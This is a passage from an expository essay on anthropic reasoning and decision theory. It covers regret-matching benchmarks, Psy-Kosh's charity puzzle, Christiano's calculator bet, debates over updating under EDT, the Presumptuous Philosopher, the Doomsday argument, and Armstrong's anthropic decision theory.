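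They first tried Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes. It finished on 28% of the instances and failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points and on other problems with more than about 20,000. They then looked for equilibria for CDT using gradient descent and regret matching. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises U fastest. Regret matching keeps a running total, for each act, of how much better it would have done than the current mixture, then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. The variant in the table, RM+, resets negative totals to zero.

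| Problem and approximate size | Gurobi | Gradient descent | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 7,000 points | 8.58 in 1 min 36 s | 8.58 in 0.05 s | 8.58 in 0.05 s |
| Simulation, 4 million | no result | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
| Privacy, 2.2 million | no result | 16.20, unfinished after 4 hours | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65 in 6 min |
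| Random, 23 million | no result | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

RM+ converged on 90% of the instances and plain gradient descent on 72%. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on 98%, but only after the researchers tried 27 settings for each problem and kept the best. RM+ needs no such tuning. It also reached the highest value found by any method on 70% of the instances, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent.

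In the results the paper highlights, the faster methods found the best policy whenever Gurobi finished and could confirm it. But on the random problem with 42,000 points, RM+ settled on a policy worth 0.65, while Gurobi had found one worth 0.69. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best.

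## Two cases where the credence is agreed and the bet is still disputed

Philosophers dispute Beauty's credence on waking and the driver's credence at a junction. The clash between the best plan and the choice that later looks best does not depend on such disputes, because it also occurs in cases where hardly anyone disputes the credence. One example involves ten people giving to charity, and another involves a bet on a calculator's answer.

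### Ten people and a charity

"Outlawing Anthropics", a 2009 LessWrong post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a dilemma in which a machine makes 20 copies of you. Depending on a digit of pi that you don't know, it puts either 18 in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, or 2 in green and 18 in red. Yudkowsky asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one, and he does it if they all agree. Suppose you care equally about all the copies. Before the experiment, a policy of agreeing loses $20 on average. But if you wake in a green room and become 90% confident that most of the rooms are green, agreeing seems to gain $5.60 on average.

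Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who updates on anthropic evidence would rewrite itself to stop doing so. This made him uneasy, because an agent who ignored such evidence might have no grounds for denying that it was a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by chance with false memories. *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* responds by examining what the agent cares about, such as whether it wants gains only for one particular body.

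The commenter Psy-Kosh showed that the dilemma doesn't depend on copying, since 20 ordinary people could draw marbles from a bucket and play for the same stakes. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the puzzle with ten people who all want to help the same charity. The organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and on tails he makes nine. He tells each person only whether she is a decider, and then each decider says "yea" or "nay". If they all say nay, he donates $700. If they all say yea, he donates $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

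Before the toss, a policy of saying yea is worth (1/2)(1,000) + (1/2)(100) = $550, so the group should plan to say nay and be sure of $700. Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. You were nine times as likely to be one if the coin landed tails, so your credence in tails rises to 90%. If all the deciders will answer as you do, saying yea now seems to be worth (0.9)(1,000) + (0.1)(100) = $910.

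A few commenters denied that the credence should be 90%, but most accepted it. You might not have been a decider, so learning that you are one is ordinary evidence. It can even be worth money, as in one commenter's example of an outsider who opens one of the ten doors at random and then makes the decision alone. She should say yea if she finds a decider and nay if she doesn't, which raises the average donation to $805.

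The deciders can't profit in the same way, because however the coin lands, only people who have heard that they are deciders get to choose. Nine of the ten people always favour the correct side of the coin, but on heads the one person who is misled makes the decision.

| What you know | Average donation if all deciders say yea | If all say nay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $550 | $700 |
| You are a decider | $910 | $700 |
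| You are not a decider | $190 | $700 |

You have an even chance of being a decider, and $550 is the average of $910 and $190. The $910 is therefore correct if you know you are a decider, but it leaves out the cases where you would have had no vote and would have hoped that the deciders would say nay.

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* asks readers to find the error in the later calculation, and doesn't accept an appeal to the original plan as a full answer. Several readers replied that a decider can't assume the others will copy her. Under CDT she takes their answers as given. If she expects them to say nay, saying yea is worth only $10, because on tails it causes a disagreement, while saying nay is worth $700. If she expects them to say yea, saying yea is worth $910 and saying nay is worth $70. So CDT lets the group keep to its plan, but also lets it settle on yea, which is worse.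 The group faces a coordination problem, like the two copies who choose between A and B.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky a different fix, in which each person takes credit only for her share of a joint decision. In Psy-Kosh's puzzle, a decider who does this values yea at (0.9)(1,000/9) + (0.1)(100) = $110 and nay at (0.9)(700/9) + (0.1)(700) = $140. She says nay, because dividing by nine on tails cancels her update. The fix gives the right answer, but it is hard to justify from the effects of her choice. Any one of the nine can prevent the donation by disagreeing, so it isn't obvious that each is responsible for only a ninth of it.

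The 90% credence would lead to the right choice if each decider controlled her own donation. A policy of saying yea would then raise (1/2)(9 × 1,000) + (1/2)(100) = $4,550 on average, compared with $3,500 for nay, the same ratio as $910 to $700. A decider who reasons her way to yea in the original puzzle is treating one shared donation as if it were nine.

### A calculator that is right 99% of the time

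The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano found a similar problem in a case where the number of people is the same in every possible world. Someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement X that you think is equally likely to be true or false. You check X on a calculator that errs at random 1% of the time, and the display reads "true". It seems clear that your credence in X should now be 99% and that you should risk at most $99 to win $1.

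Christiano then assumes that the universe is large enough to contain many copies of you, N in total, who each face this choice with their own calculator. You care about the total money they make, and you follow EDT, so you count the winnings of every copy who sees the same display and therefore chooses as you do. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", compared with only 0.01N if X is false.

Suppose the bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. With a credence of 99% in X, you value accepting it at

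(0.99)(0.99N)(1) − (0.01)(0.01N)(1,000) = 0.88N dollars.

So you accept the bet, although a single bettor with a 99% credence would expect to lose about $9 on it. You would risk up to $9,801 to win $1. For a single bettor, those odds (99² to 1) match a credence of about 99.99%. If you learned that you had no copies, you would go back to risking at most $99 to win $1, even though you would be no less sure of X.

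| Bettor | Odds on X from credence | Ratio of bets counted | Odds at which she bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, CDT | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Doesn't update, EDT | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Updates, EDT | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |
| Doesn't update, CDT | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The pattern is the same as for Beauty, whose bets make sense under CDT with thirding or EDT with double halfing. But not updating is much harder to accept here as a view about what to believe, because your credence in X would stay at 1/2 even after a very reliable calculator had shown that X was true.

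### Counting the same fact twice

In both cases, critics object that the agent uses one fact twice, first to set her credence and then to set the stakes. If X is true, 99 times as many copies see "true". This raises the agent's credence in X and also leads her to count 99 times as many winning bets. In Psy-Kosh's puzzle, the fact is that tails produces nine deciders. A decider uses it to raise the odds of tails to 9 to 1, then credits her own choice with the whole donation, even though the donation depends on all nine deciders.

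Choosing an ex ante policy removes the problem because the fact enters the calculation only once. Before anybody looks at a calculator, a policy of betting on X after seeing "true", at a risk of L dollars to win $1, is worth

(1/2)(0.99N)(1) − (1/2)(0.01N)(L).

This is positive only if L is below 99. A policy of accepting the $1,000 bet loses about $4.50 per copy in the universe. In Psy-Kosh's puzzle, the calculation before the toss gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2 and counts each donation once.

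Christiano proposes that followers of EDT use their original probabilities when they calculate expected utility. He regards updating as a description of what happens inside that calculation. If "belief" means the odds at which you would bet, then your 99% belief in X is a result of applying EDT, so you shouldn't also use it as an input.

Some of Christiano's readers preferred to keep the update and treat more decisions as linked. Suppose each copy bets on whatever her own calculator shows, and you regard all N choices as linked to yours. Then 0.99N copies win and 0.01N lose whether X is true or false, so you would again risk at most $99. The double counting disappears because the number of linked bets no longer depends on X.

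Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026), finds this kind of answer unsatisfying because it makes whether a bet is sensible depend on how many other people, facing other questions elsewhere, choose as you do. If one question were important enough and common enough across the universe, EDT could still recommend making an exception for it and counting twice.

Finnveden also has an example in which the new information comes from a proof. Two mathematical statements each have an independent probability of 1/2 of being true. Half of your copies try to prove one, half try to prove the other, and every copy whose statement is true succeeds. You prove yours, so your credence that both are true rises from 1/4 to 1/2. All the copies can bet if both statements are true, but only half can if yours is the only true one. An EDT agent who links her choice to all the other copies' choices therefore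 counts twice as many bets when both statements are true, and accepts odds of 2 to 1 on both being true when 1 to 1 would be right.

A bookie can exploit this. Before you try the proof, he offers a bet that costs you $1 if both statements are true and pays you $1.10 if only yours is. After you succeed, he offers one that pays you 70 cents if both are true and costs you $1.20 if only yours is. Because you give double weight to the outcome where both are true, the later bet seems to gain you 10 cents. If you take both bets, you lose 30 cents if both statements are true and 10 cents if only yours is. If yours is false, no money changes hands. Another commenter noticed that the structure is almost identical to that of Conitzer's coloured rooms, with a proof in place of a colour.

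### A defence of updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) argues that none of this shows that a follower of EDT should stop updating. Its main example is Briggs's Dutch book against a thirder who follows EDT. On Sunday, Beauty can see that the Sunday bet and the waking bets together guarantee a loss. If she can commit herself then, under EDT she should commit to refusing the waking bets. She can do this without giving up any belief, because committing is the best act open to her at the time.

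If she hasn't committed herself beforehand, she wakes up believing that tails is likely and that the bet is a good one. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it. The combination has an expected loss when judged from Sunday, but she is no longer choosing on Sunday, so that loss is no objection to taking the bet now. He compares this with a case in which a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicted that you would pay on tails. DiGiovanni thinks you should commit to paying if you get the chance beforehand, but that you can keep your money if you first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

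One objection is that a belief should guide action. If Beauty commits herself to acting as though she had never updated, it is unclear in what sense she still holds the updated belief. DiGiovanni answers that EDT ranks only available acts. Once she has committed herself, she can no longer take the waking bet, so declining it doesn't conflict with her belief. Where she has made no commitment, the belief guides her as usual.

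Someone might also hold, as a basic principle, that every choice should be the best one from the original standpoint. DiGiovanni admits he can't refute this. But he points out that a Dutch book is unnecessary for anyone who already accepts the principle and gives anyone who rejects it no reason to reconsider. In a comment under the post, he cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argued in 2015 that rationality applies to a person at a single time. Different people can each act rationally and still bring about a predictable result that is bad for all of them. On Hedden's view, the same is true of one person at different times.

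The rest of the defence is an objection to making beliefs depend on decision theory or values. The Dutch book works only against someone who follows EDT and cares about the winnings of her other wakings. If that is a reason not to update, then a follower of CDT should update and a follower of EDT shouldn't, and an altruist and an egoist with the same evidence should disagree about how the coin landed. *CDT=EDT=UDT* comes close to accepting this, suggesting we can think of the correct anthropic rule as depending on which of the two decision theories we prefer. DiGiovanni finds this dependence bizarrely ad hoc. He isn't certain that EDT is correct, and he can't think of any other subject in which his beliefs about the world should vary with his views about how to act. Carlsmith similarly wonders why people change their beliefs in order to make a particular bet when they could simply make it.

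He also gives a positive argument for updating. Suppose you know only that you exist in a certain world. If "I" refers to a first-person perspective, you are equally likely to be any of the observers there. The result is SSA with a wide reference class if you were certain to exist in any suitable world, and SIA if your chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers. Under either rule, you update when your evidence is more common in one world than in another.

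Finally, he argues that refusing to update can fail by the critics' own standard. Adapting a case of Carlsmith's, he imagines ten people in separate cubicles. God chooses one of them at random and tosses a coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If they all take it, together they gain $5 on heads and lose $10 on tails, an average loss of $2.50.

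A woman who follows the minimal rule doesn't update when she sees that her jacket is red, because someone was going to wear a red one either way. She may also count only her own bet, if she isn't sure the others will choose as she does or cares only about her own money. She then values the bet at (1/2)(5) − (1/2)(1) = $2 and accepts. Unlike the calculator bettor, who counted a fact twice, she hasn't counted the jacket's color at all. If she had updated on it, her credence in heads would have been 1/11, and she would have refused.

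This example is a good objection to the idea that followers of EDT can fix their bets just by choosing the right rule for updating, because how much a person needs to update depends on how many other choices she counts, and that can vary from case to case. But it isn't an objection to choosing the policy directly. The bet is a bad one when judged before God hands out the jackets, so a person can refuse it without deciding what to believe on seeing red.

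### Replies to the defence

In the discussion of DiGiovanni's post, Dai argued that an agent often expects its future self to be better informed, so it won't want to fix each future choice in advance. It would do better to make itself updateless and let its future self work out the details. Most agents in the universe would then descend from agents that had done this, and hardly any would still update, which Dai thought would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and that no predecessor has bound him.

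Dai then asked which prior such an agent should return to. A person who becomes updateless today could keep today's probabilities. But he could also reason that his 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about it, and that it was only an accident that he hadn't. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct, since the teenager's standpoint isn't his own. That is consistent, but it makes how a person should bet depend on when he first considered committing himself. If two people with the same evidence and aims faced the calculator bet, one could refuse to risk $1,000 for $1 because she had made the resolution the day before, while the other accepted.

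Another commenter compared the two theories to recipes for purple paint. In one, the red goes in before the blue, and in the other it goes in after. Both work, but someone who finds both convincing and adds red twice won't get purple. In the same way, you can allow for Beauty's extra waking on tails by changing the probabilities or by changing the stakes, but not both. DiGiovanni answered that the comparison assumes SIA and EDT are two ways of doing one job. He regards SIA as a theory of what to believe and EDT as a theory of what to do, and he never set out to match the best policy from the original standpoint. The commenter also complained that DiGiovanni had assumed without argument that you are equally likely to be any observer in your world. This seems fair, since DiGiovanni calls the assumption only a plausible alternative.

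DiGiovanni developed his side of the dispute in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), which argues that a strong feeling about which option to choose isn't itself a reason to choose it. Such feelings can help people discover reasons, but those reasons have to be convincing on their own. He also argues that avoiding a Dutch book by adding a commitment isn't ad hoc, because the agent's existing beliefs and values already recommend making that commitment.

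This is a good answer to someone who merely feels that 99 to 1 is the right price for the calculator bet, but there is also an argument for that price. Christiano's bettor wants her copies to have as much money as possible in total, and working out the results in advance shows that betting at 1,000 to 1 will on average leave them with less. DiGiovanni can still say that the bettor has since learned something about X. The disagreement is over whether she should use that information to choose for everyone who saw the same display, when she knows that the number of such people depends on X.

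Finnveden calls the failures of updating EDT "accounting errors" and notes that they occur in mundane situations and in some cases leave an agent worse off than CDT would. He has also described a plan that an earlier commitment can't easily prevent. An agent who cares only about how much money goes to a charity has $10. She can donate it or buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also create up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. She considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies with exactly the experiences she is having now.

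The ticket is really worth $1. But under SIA she gives extra weight to the possibility in which many people share her experiences, so her credence that the ticket wins, given that she follows the plan, is (1,001 × 0.01) ÷ (1,001 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 91%. Under EDT she therefore values the plan at $91 and buys the ticket. Committing at this point wouldn't help, because the plan already looks good to her when she makes it.

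A defender of updating agreed that the plan is bad but blamed EDT for favoring acts that would be good news. He suggested keeping the update and adopting a decision theory that evaluates acts by their effects. Another participant knew of no case where EDT leads to such a mistake without anthropic updating, and replied that if there are none, the problem is the combination of EDT and updating.

But Finnveden doesn't think that followers of EDT can simply keep their original probabilities, because nobody has a complete set of them. People form many of their beliefs only when asked, and those beliefs often contradict one another. To turn them into a coherent prior, a person has to reason and learn, and the example with the two proofs suggests that reasoning can itself cause double counting. One participant replied that agents whose choices are linked must share whatever basic beliefs they need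 to apply EDT at all, so differences in those beliefs couldn't cause the problem. Finnveden found this plausible but doubted that all linked agents would start from the same beliefs.

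## The Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument

In most of the cases so far, a coin toss sets odds that everyone accepts, and an agent can use them to choose a policy. Philosophers and scientists also apply SIA and SSA to the real universe, where no coin toss sets the odds. SIA seems to imply that the universe contains vastly more observers than the physical evidence suggests, and SSA seems to imply that humanity will probably die out early. Dai and Armstrong tried to defuse these conclusions by asking what someone who hears the arguments should do.

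### A philosopher who doesn't need the experiment

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, sets the story in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two, T1 and T2, and the evidence favours neither. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one theory when a philosopher tells them not to bother. The philosopher argues that, by SIA, T2 is a trillion times more likely because it has a trillion times as many observers.

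Even a reliable experiment wouldn't change the philosopher's mind. In a sequel, he bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the more populous of two new theories, and the experiment favours the other. The chance that the result is misleading is one in a million. But he began with odds of a trillion to one in favour of the more populous theory, so he still favours it by a million to one. He pays up and accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment.

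The sequel answers a defence of SIA by the physicist Ken Olum, who suggested that a theory might deserve a lower prior probability the larger the universe it proposes. Such a prior would cancel the trillion-to-one odds that the philosopher claims in the original story. But in the sequel, the universe is the same size in both theories, which differ only in how densely observers populate it. Bostrom and Ćirković add that cosmologists show no sign of preferring small universes.

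Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion is a bad result but is willing to consider accepting it, because it follows from extending the reasoning behind the thirder answer. If Beauty woke a trillion times on tails, a thirder would favour tails by a trillion to one. Anyone who accepts 1/3 in the original problem but rejects the philosopher's conclusion has to explain why the same step becomes unreasonable when the numbers are larger.

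### An early end for humanity

The physicist Brandon Carter originated the Doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. It starts from your birth rank, which is your position in the sequence of all humans. Bostrom and Ćirković put this at roughly 70 billion. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion or 200 trillion people have lived. Under SSA, with all humans as your reference class, you had a 1 in 200 billion chance of getting your rank in the shorter history and a 1 in 200 trillion chance in the longer one. Your rank is therefore a thousand times more likely in the shorter history.

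If you thought the two histories were equally likely beforehand, you should now be 99.9% sure of the shorter one. Even if you had given it only a 5% chance, you should now give it 98%.

SIA exactly cancels this effect. It first favours the longer history by a factor of a thousand, because that history contains a thousand times as many people you might be. Learning your birth rank then favours the shorter history by the same factor.

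| | 200 billion humans in total | 200 trillion humans in total |
|---|---|---|
| Before any anthropic reasoning | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, knowing your birth rank | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| SIA, not knowing your birth rank | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| SIA, knowing your birth rank | 50% | 50% |

Someone who adopts SIA to escape the Doomsday argument has to deal with the Presumptuous Philosopher. The philosopher doesn't know his birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos, so nothing cancels the factor of a trillion by which SIA favors the theory with more observers.

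### Attempts to escape both

Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA and also consider the Doomsday argument inconclusive. They let a person's reference class change with her information, so that someone who knows her birth rank need not compare herself with everyone who will ever live. Carlsmith objects that this makes it too easy to get whatever answer one wants, and that it can give the wrong one. In his example, God tosses a coin and creates a million people whichever way it lands. They all get red jackets if it lands heads, but only one does if it lands tails, and the rest get blue. A woman who sees that her jacket is red should be almost certain that the coin landed heads, and Bostrom agrees. But if her reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, everyone in it has the same evidence she does whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays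 at 1/2.

Neal (2006) noted that SIA has apparently absurd results in the philosopher's case. He proposed instead that you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, which takes into account everything you know. Your birth rank is then one of your characteristics, and a longer human history makes your existence no more or less likely, so there is no Doomsday effect. But a universe with more observers still has more chances to contain someone exactly like you.

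In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine that Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. At first, she considers every order of magnitude equally likely for the chance that life arises on a habitable planet. On Neal's method, her own existence should make her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand.

Their remedy is to multiply the probability that Alice exists by the probability that she is selected from everyone who exists. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the result is Mε × 1/M = ε. The number of observers cancels, so Alice learns only that the universe contains somebody, and T1 and T2 are equally likely again.

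The same remedy brings back the Doomsday argument. Only one person can have Alice's birth rank, so the probability that she exists is ε for any population large enough to include that rank. Multiplying by 1/N, where N is the total number of humans, then favours smaller totals. Brewer and colleagues call this effect mild. That is fair when other evidence about N is strong, but the effect multiplies the odds of 200 billion humans against 200 trillion by a thousand. They also accept that, by the same reasoning, the last human alive has some reason to think that few people lived before her, though in practice her evidence about the past would outweigh it.

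In 2026, scientists still treat these arguments as questions of evidence and still disagree about the factor of 1/N. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) also relies on conditional probabilities and finds that neither bets nor long-run frequencies give a clear answer in Sleeping Beauty.

### A dollar against a life

In 2009 Dai turned the physicists' situation into a decision. The experiment costs one dollar. If they skip it and assume that T2 is true, they will design a power plant that will blow up and kill someone if T1 is true.

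Under UDT, the physicists give each theory a probability of 1/2 and count everybody who faces the same choice. There are about a trillion times as many such people if T2 is true. If they all skip the experiment, a trillion people would each save a dollar under T2 for every person who would die under T1.

If you add up everyone's gains and losses, you should skip the experiment unless a life is worth more than about a trillion dollars. A follower of SIA and CDT would do the same, because she thinks the chance of an explosion is only about one in a trillion. If you instead average over the people who face the choice, and a life is worth V dollars, skipping the experiment is worth (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(1 − V) = 1 − V/2, so you should pay for the experiment if a life is worth more than $2.

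Dai compares this to a dispute Yudkowsky started about whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. Someone who thinks no number of specks can outweigh torture will probably also think no number of saved dollars can outweigh a death. Dai concludes that UDT in general converts anthropic problems into ethical ones.

One reader concluded that a follower of SIA who maximises utility must accept a 50% chance of killing someone to save a dollar. Some of the horror of this conclusion comes from Dai's choice of stakes. Another reader proposed using the same harm on both sides, so that each person chooses between one speck of dust if the universe is large and a hundred specks if it is small. Adding up the harms is much easier to accept in this version, and a person who does so will choose the hundred specks. The anthropic part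 of the problem is the same in both versions, so the objection to trading lives for dollars is separate from it.

Someone else said he cared only about whichever universe was real, so he would pay for the experiment, and he took this to mean that he implicitly rejected SIA. But people who add and people who average can both care only about the real universe. None of them knows which universe that is, so they still have to decide how much a trillion people's savings count if it is the large one.

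Dai was unsure what to do with the result. He had argued that individuals who are harder to specify in a complete description of the world should get less weight, and also that the choice of a prior might be more or less arbitrary.

### How much a selfish philosopher would stake

In Armstrong's version of the story, the large universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers as the small one. It also has a trillion trillion presumptuous philosophers, while the small one has only one. This difference in the number of philosophers is essential because, if each universe had exactly one, SIA would make the large universe a trillion trillion times more likely, but an observer who then learned he was the philosopher would have to reduce its odds by the same factor.

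Armstrong says that a philosopher who wants to maximise total welfare should bet on the large universe at odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, because if the universe is large, a trillion trillion philosophers collect winnings. A selfish philosopher doesn't benefit from the others' winnings, so according to Armstrong he should bet only at even odds, and the paradox disappears.

The claim about selfish philosophers doesn't fit Armstrong's own distinction between physical and psychological selfishness. Let n be a trillion trillion, and let the bet win W in the large universe and lose L in the small one. Suppose, as with Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, that the large universe contains all n possible philosophers and the small one contains just one, who is equally likely to be any of the n.

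| What the philosopher cares about | Value of the bet | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | nW/2 − L/2 | L < nW |
| Average welfare | W/2 − L/2 | L < W |
| The person with his body | W/2 − L/(2n) | L < nW |
| Himself, or whichever philosopher exists in the small universe | W/2 − L/2 | L < W |

Only the psychologically selfish philosopher, in the last row, bets at even odds. The physically selfish one would risk a million dollars to win a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. He can't explain this by all the other people who would win, since he doesn't care about them. His reason is that if the universe is small, he almost certainly doesn't exist and has nothing to lose. This is very close to the reasoning that made the original philosopher seem presumptuous.

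A critic of Armstrong's claim pointed out that betting at even odds seems to assume that the philosopher would exist in either universe. He imagined a button that does nothing in the small universe but, in the large one, kills everybody who wouldn't have existed if the universe had been small. A philosopher who was sure of existing either way could press it without fear, but nobody in the story has reason to be sure. The psychologically selfish philosopher accepts even odds because he cares about a possible stranger with his mind, a preference that is coherent but odd to call selfish.

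Averaging doesn't reliably keep the bets modest either. If the average includes enough people who exist under either theory, a philosopher who averages bets almost like one who adds, as with Beauty's coupon. Carlsmith notes that SSA likewise makes the populous theory nearly certain if the reference class includes enough outsiders.

Armstrong admits that, for the philosopher who cares about total welfare, the bet is as strange as any other case where a huge utility outweighs a tiny probability. Carlsmith finds the same weakness in SIA, since we can invent theories with more and more copies of you faster than we can find reasons to doubt them. One of his examples is the theory that when you next leave the room, you will find yourself in a huge crowd of people exactly like you, all leaving identical rooms. Under SIA, you should believe such a theory unless its prior probability is extremely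 low. ADT doesn't require you to believe it, but you should bet on it if you want your copies to have as much money as possible in total.

So an altruist who follows ADT can consistently say that the universe is probably small and bet that it is large. Suppose the experiment favours the small universe, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. By ordinary updating from 1/2, he is 99.9999% confident that the universe is small. But a trillion trillion people would share his winnings if it were large, so he would still accept odds of up to a million trillion to one, even though he expects to lose the bet.

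### A coupon on survival

Armstrong looks for a decision to replace the probability that the Doomsday argument produces. Let X be an event that would ensure humanity's survival, and let p be its probability. If X happens, Ω people will live in total, and otherwise a smaller number, ω, will. Let Y be an unrelated event with the same probability. You can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens.

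Someone who adds up welfare values the coupons equally. For someone who averages it over everyone who ever lives, an extra pound is worth 1/Ω in the larger population and 1/ω in the smaller one. The coupon on X pays only in the larger population, while the coupon on Y may pay in either:

value of the X coupon = p/Ω

value of the Y coupon = p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

The Y coupon is therefore worth p + (1 − p)Ω/ω times as much. If p is 1/2 and survival would make the total population ten times larger, this comes to 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, it is about 500.

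A believer in the Doomsday argument would pay for the coupons in the same ratios. In the tenfold case, SSA reduces her credence in X from 1/2 to 1/11 once she knows her birth rank and leaves her credence in Y at 1/2, so she would pay 5.5 times as much for the Y coupon. But the average utilitarian still gives X a probability of p. He prefers the Y coupon because a pound raises the average more when fewer people have ever lived. Armstrong calls this a quirk of average utilitarianism.

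The effect depends on the pound going to just one person. If every human who ever lives received a pound when the chosen event happened, either coupon would raise the average by £1 with probability p, so they would be equally valuable. The effect also shrinks if the average includes other species. If intelligent aliens, who exist whether or not humanity survives, outnumber the smaller human population by 100 to 1, the ratio in the tenfold case falls from 5.5 to about 1.04.

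Armstrong says that psychologically selfish people behave like average utilitarians, but he calculates the value of the coupons only for average utilitarians. Whether or not X happens later, a selfish person alive today exists and can buy the same things with a pound, so she should value both coupons at p times a pound. To make her prefer Y, Armstrong would have to divide her pound among future people she cares nothing about. The same difficulty arose for the selfish woman who knows she is in Room 1.

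Armstrong concludes that nobody has reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. The calculation shows that a preference for the Y coupon need not come from fear. But because it assumes p from the beginning, it can't show that p is the right probability of survival for somebody who knows her birth rank.

### Infinitely many observers

Many cosmologists think that the universe may be infinite, which is a problem for both rules. SIA overwhelmingly favors a theory with infinitely many observers over any theory with finitely many. Carlsmith accepts that the best version of SIA probably makes us certain that the universe is infinite, even without astronomical evidence. SSA instead makes you certain that the population is finite if you can narrow down your position to some finite group, because your chance of being in that group would be zero in an infinite population.

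SIA can fail even when every theory predicts a finite number of observers. Suppose that theory number k has a probability of 1/2ᵏ and predicts a trillion to the power of k observers. Each theory then gets half a trillion times as much weight as the one before. The total weight is infinite, so SIA yields no probabilities. As Armstrong notes, this happens whenever the expected number of observers is infinite.

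Comparing two infinite worlds is no easier. In an example of Carlsmith's, God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. On heads, one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue ones. On tails, everyone has a red one. If your jacket is red, tails seems far more likely. But there are infinitely many red jackets either way, so SIA multiplies both probabilities by infinity, while SSA divides infinity by infinity. One could instead measure the proportion of red jackets inside an ever-growing sphere, but then rearranging the same people could change what each of them should believe.

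Armstrong says that ADT works as usual with infinitely many agents if their utilities are bounded or if they have a finite number of options. A finite number of options doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose that infinitely many copies of Beauty exist however the coin lands, and each can either buy or refuse a coupon that costs x and pays £1 on tails. If Beauty adds up everyone's money, buying brings an infinite gain on tails and an infinite loss on heads, so its expected value is undefined even though she has only two options.

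Bounded utilities solve this problem. Suppose that Beauty's utility approaches 1 as the copies' total winnings grow, approaches −1 as their total losses grow, and reaches these limits when the totals are infinite. Buying is then worth (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(−1) = 0. But it is worth zero at every price between nothing and £1, so she is as willing to pay 99p as 1p.

She could get more useful answers by giving the copies weights that add up to a finite total. Dai's idea of discounting individuals who are hard to specify could do this. Her prices would then depend on the weights, much as they would otherwise depend on a probability distribution over which copy she is.

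### Whether the question is about bets at all

Carlsmith says little about betting in his defence of SIA because he doubts that betting can settle what to believe, since a person's bets depend so much on her decision theory and her values. Bets can fail to match beliefs outside anthropics too, as in the case of the forged money. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that her sandwich is poisoned may refuse an even-money bet that it is, because money is worth less to her if she is about to die.

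He also thinks that bets are often irrelevant. When he wonders whether there is a multiverse, or whether humanity's place in history suggests that it will never reach the stars, he wants to know what the world is like. A person often can't decide how to bet until she has some idea of what the world is like.

Choosing a policy still requires a prior. In Sleeping Beauty, the coin supplies it. In the philosopher's story, Bostrom stipulates that the evidence favours neither theory, and Armstrong gives his survival event a probability of p. Outside such stories, people have to estimate the prior, and the evidence they use may already raise anthropic questions.

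The origin of life is an example. Life appeared on Earth within roughly half a billion years, which suggests that it starts easily. But any observers, however rare, would find that life had already begun on their planet. Brewer and colleagues show that published analyses differ over which facts to treat as background and which as new evidence. They also report that an early finding that life starts easily depended largely on an unintentionally informative prior. Their own analysis allows that life may be very rare. Anyone betting on how common life is would have to make these choices about evidence and priors before having a probability to use.

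A follower of UDT could judge her policy from an earlier prior that ignores the existence of life on Earth. She would then handle the selection effect by counting who makes the bet in each possible universe. But she would still need a prior probability for every rate at which life might start, and she can't get one from her concern for other people.

Dai holds that a belief should matter to some decision, and that without this constraint a person might as well believe anything. Others who favour the approach add that a change in decision theory can undo any change in how we assign probabilities, leaving behaviour unchanged. On this view, a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT have nothing to disagree about in the original Sleeping Beauty problem.

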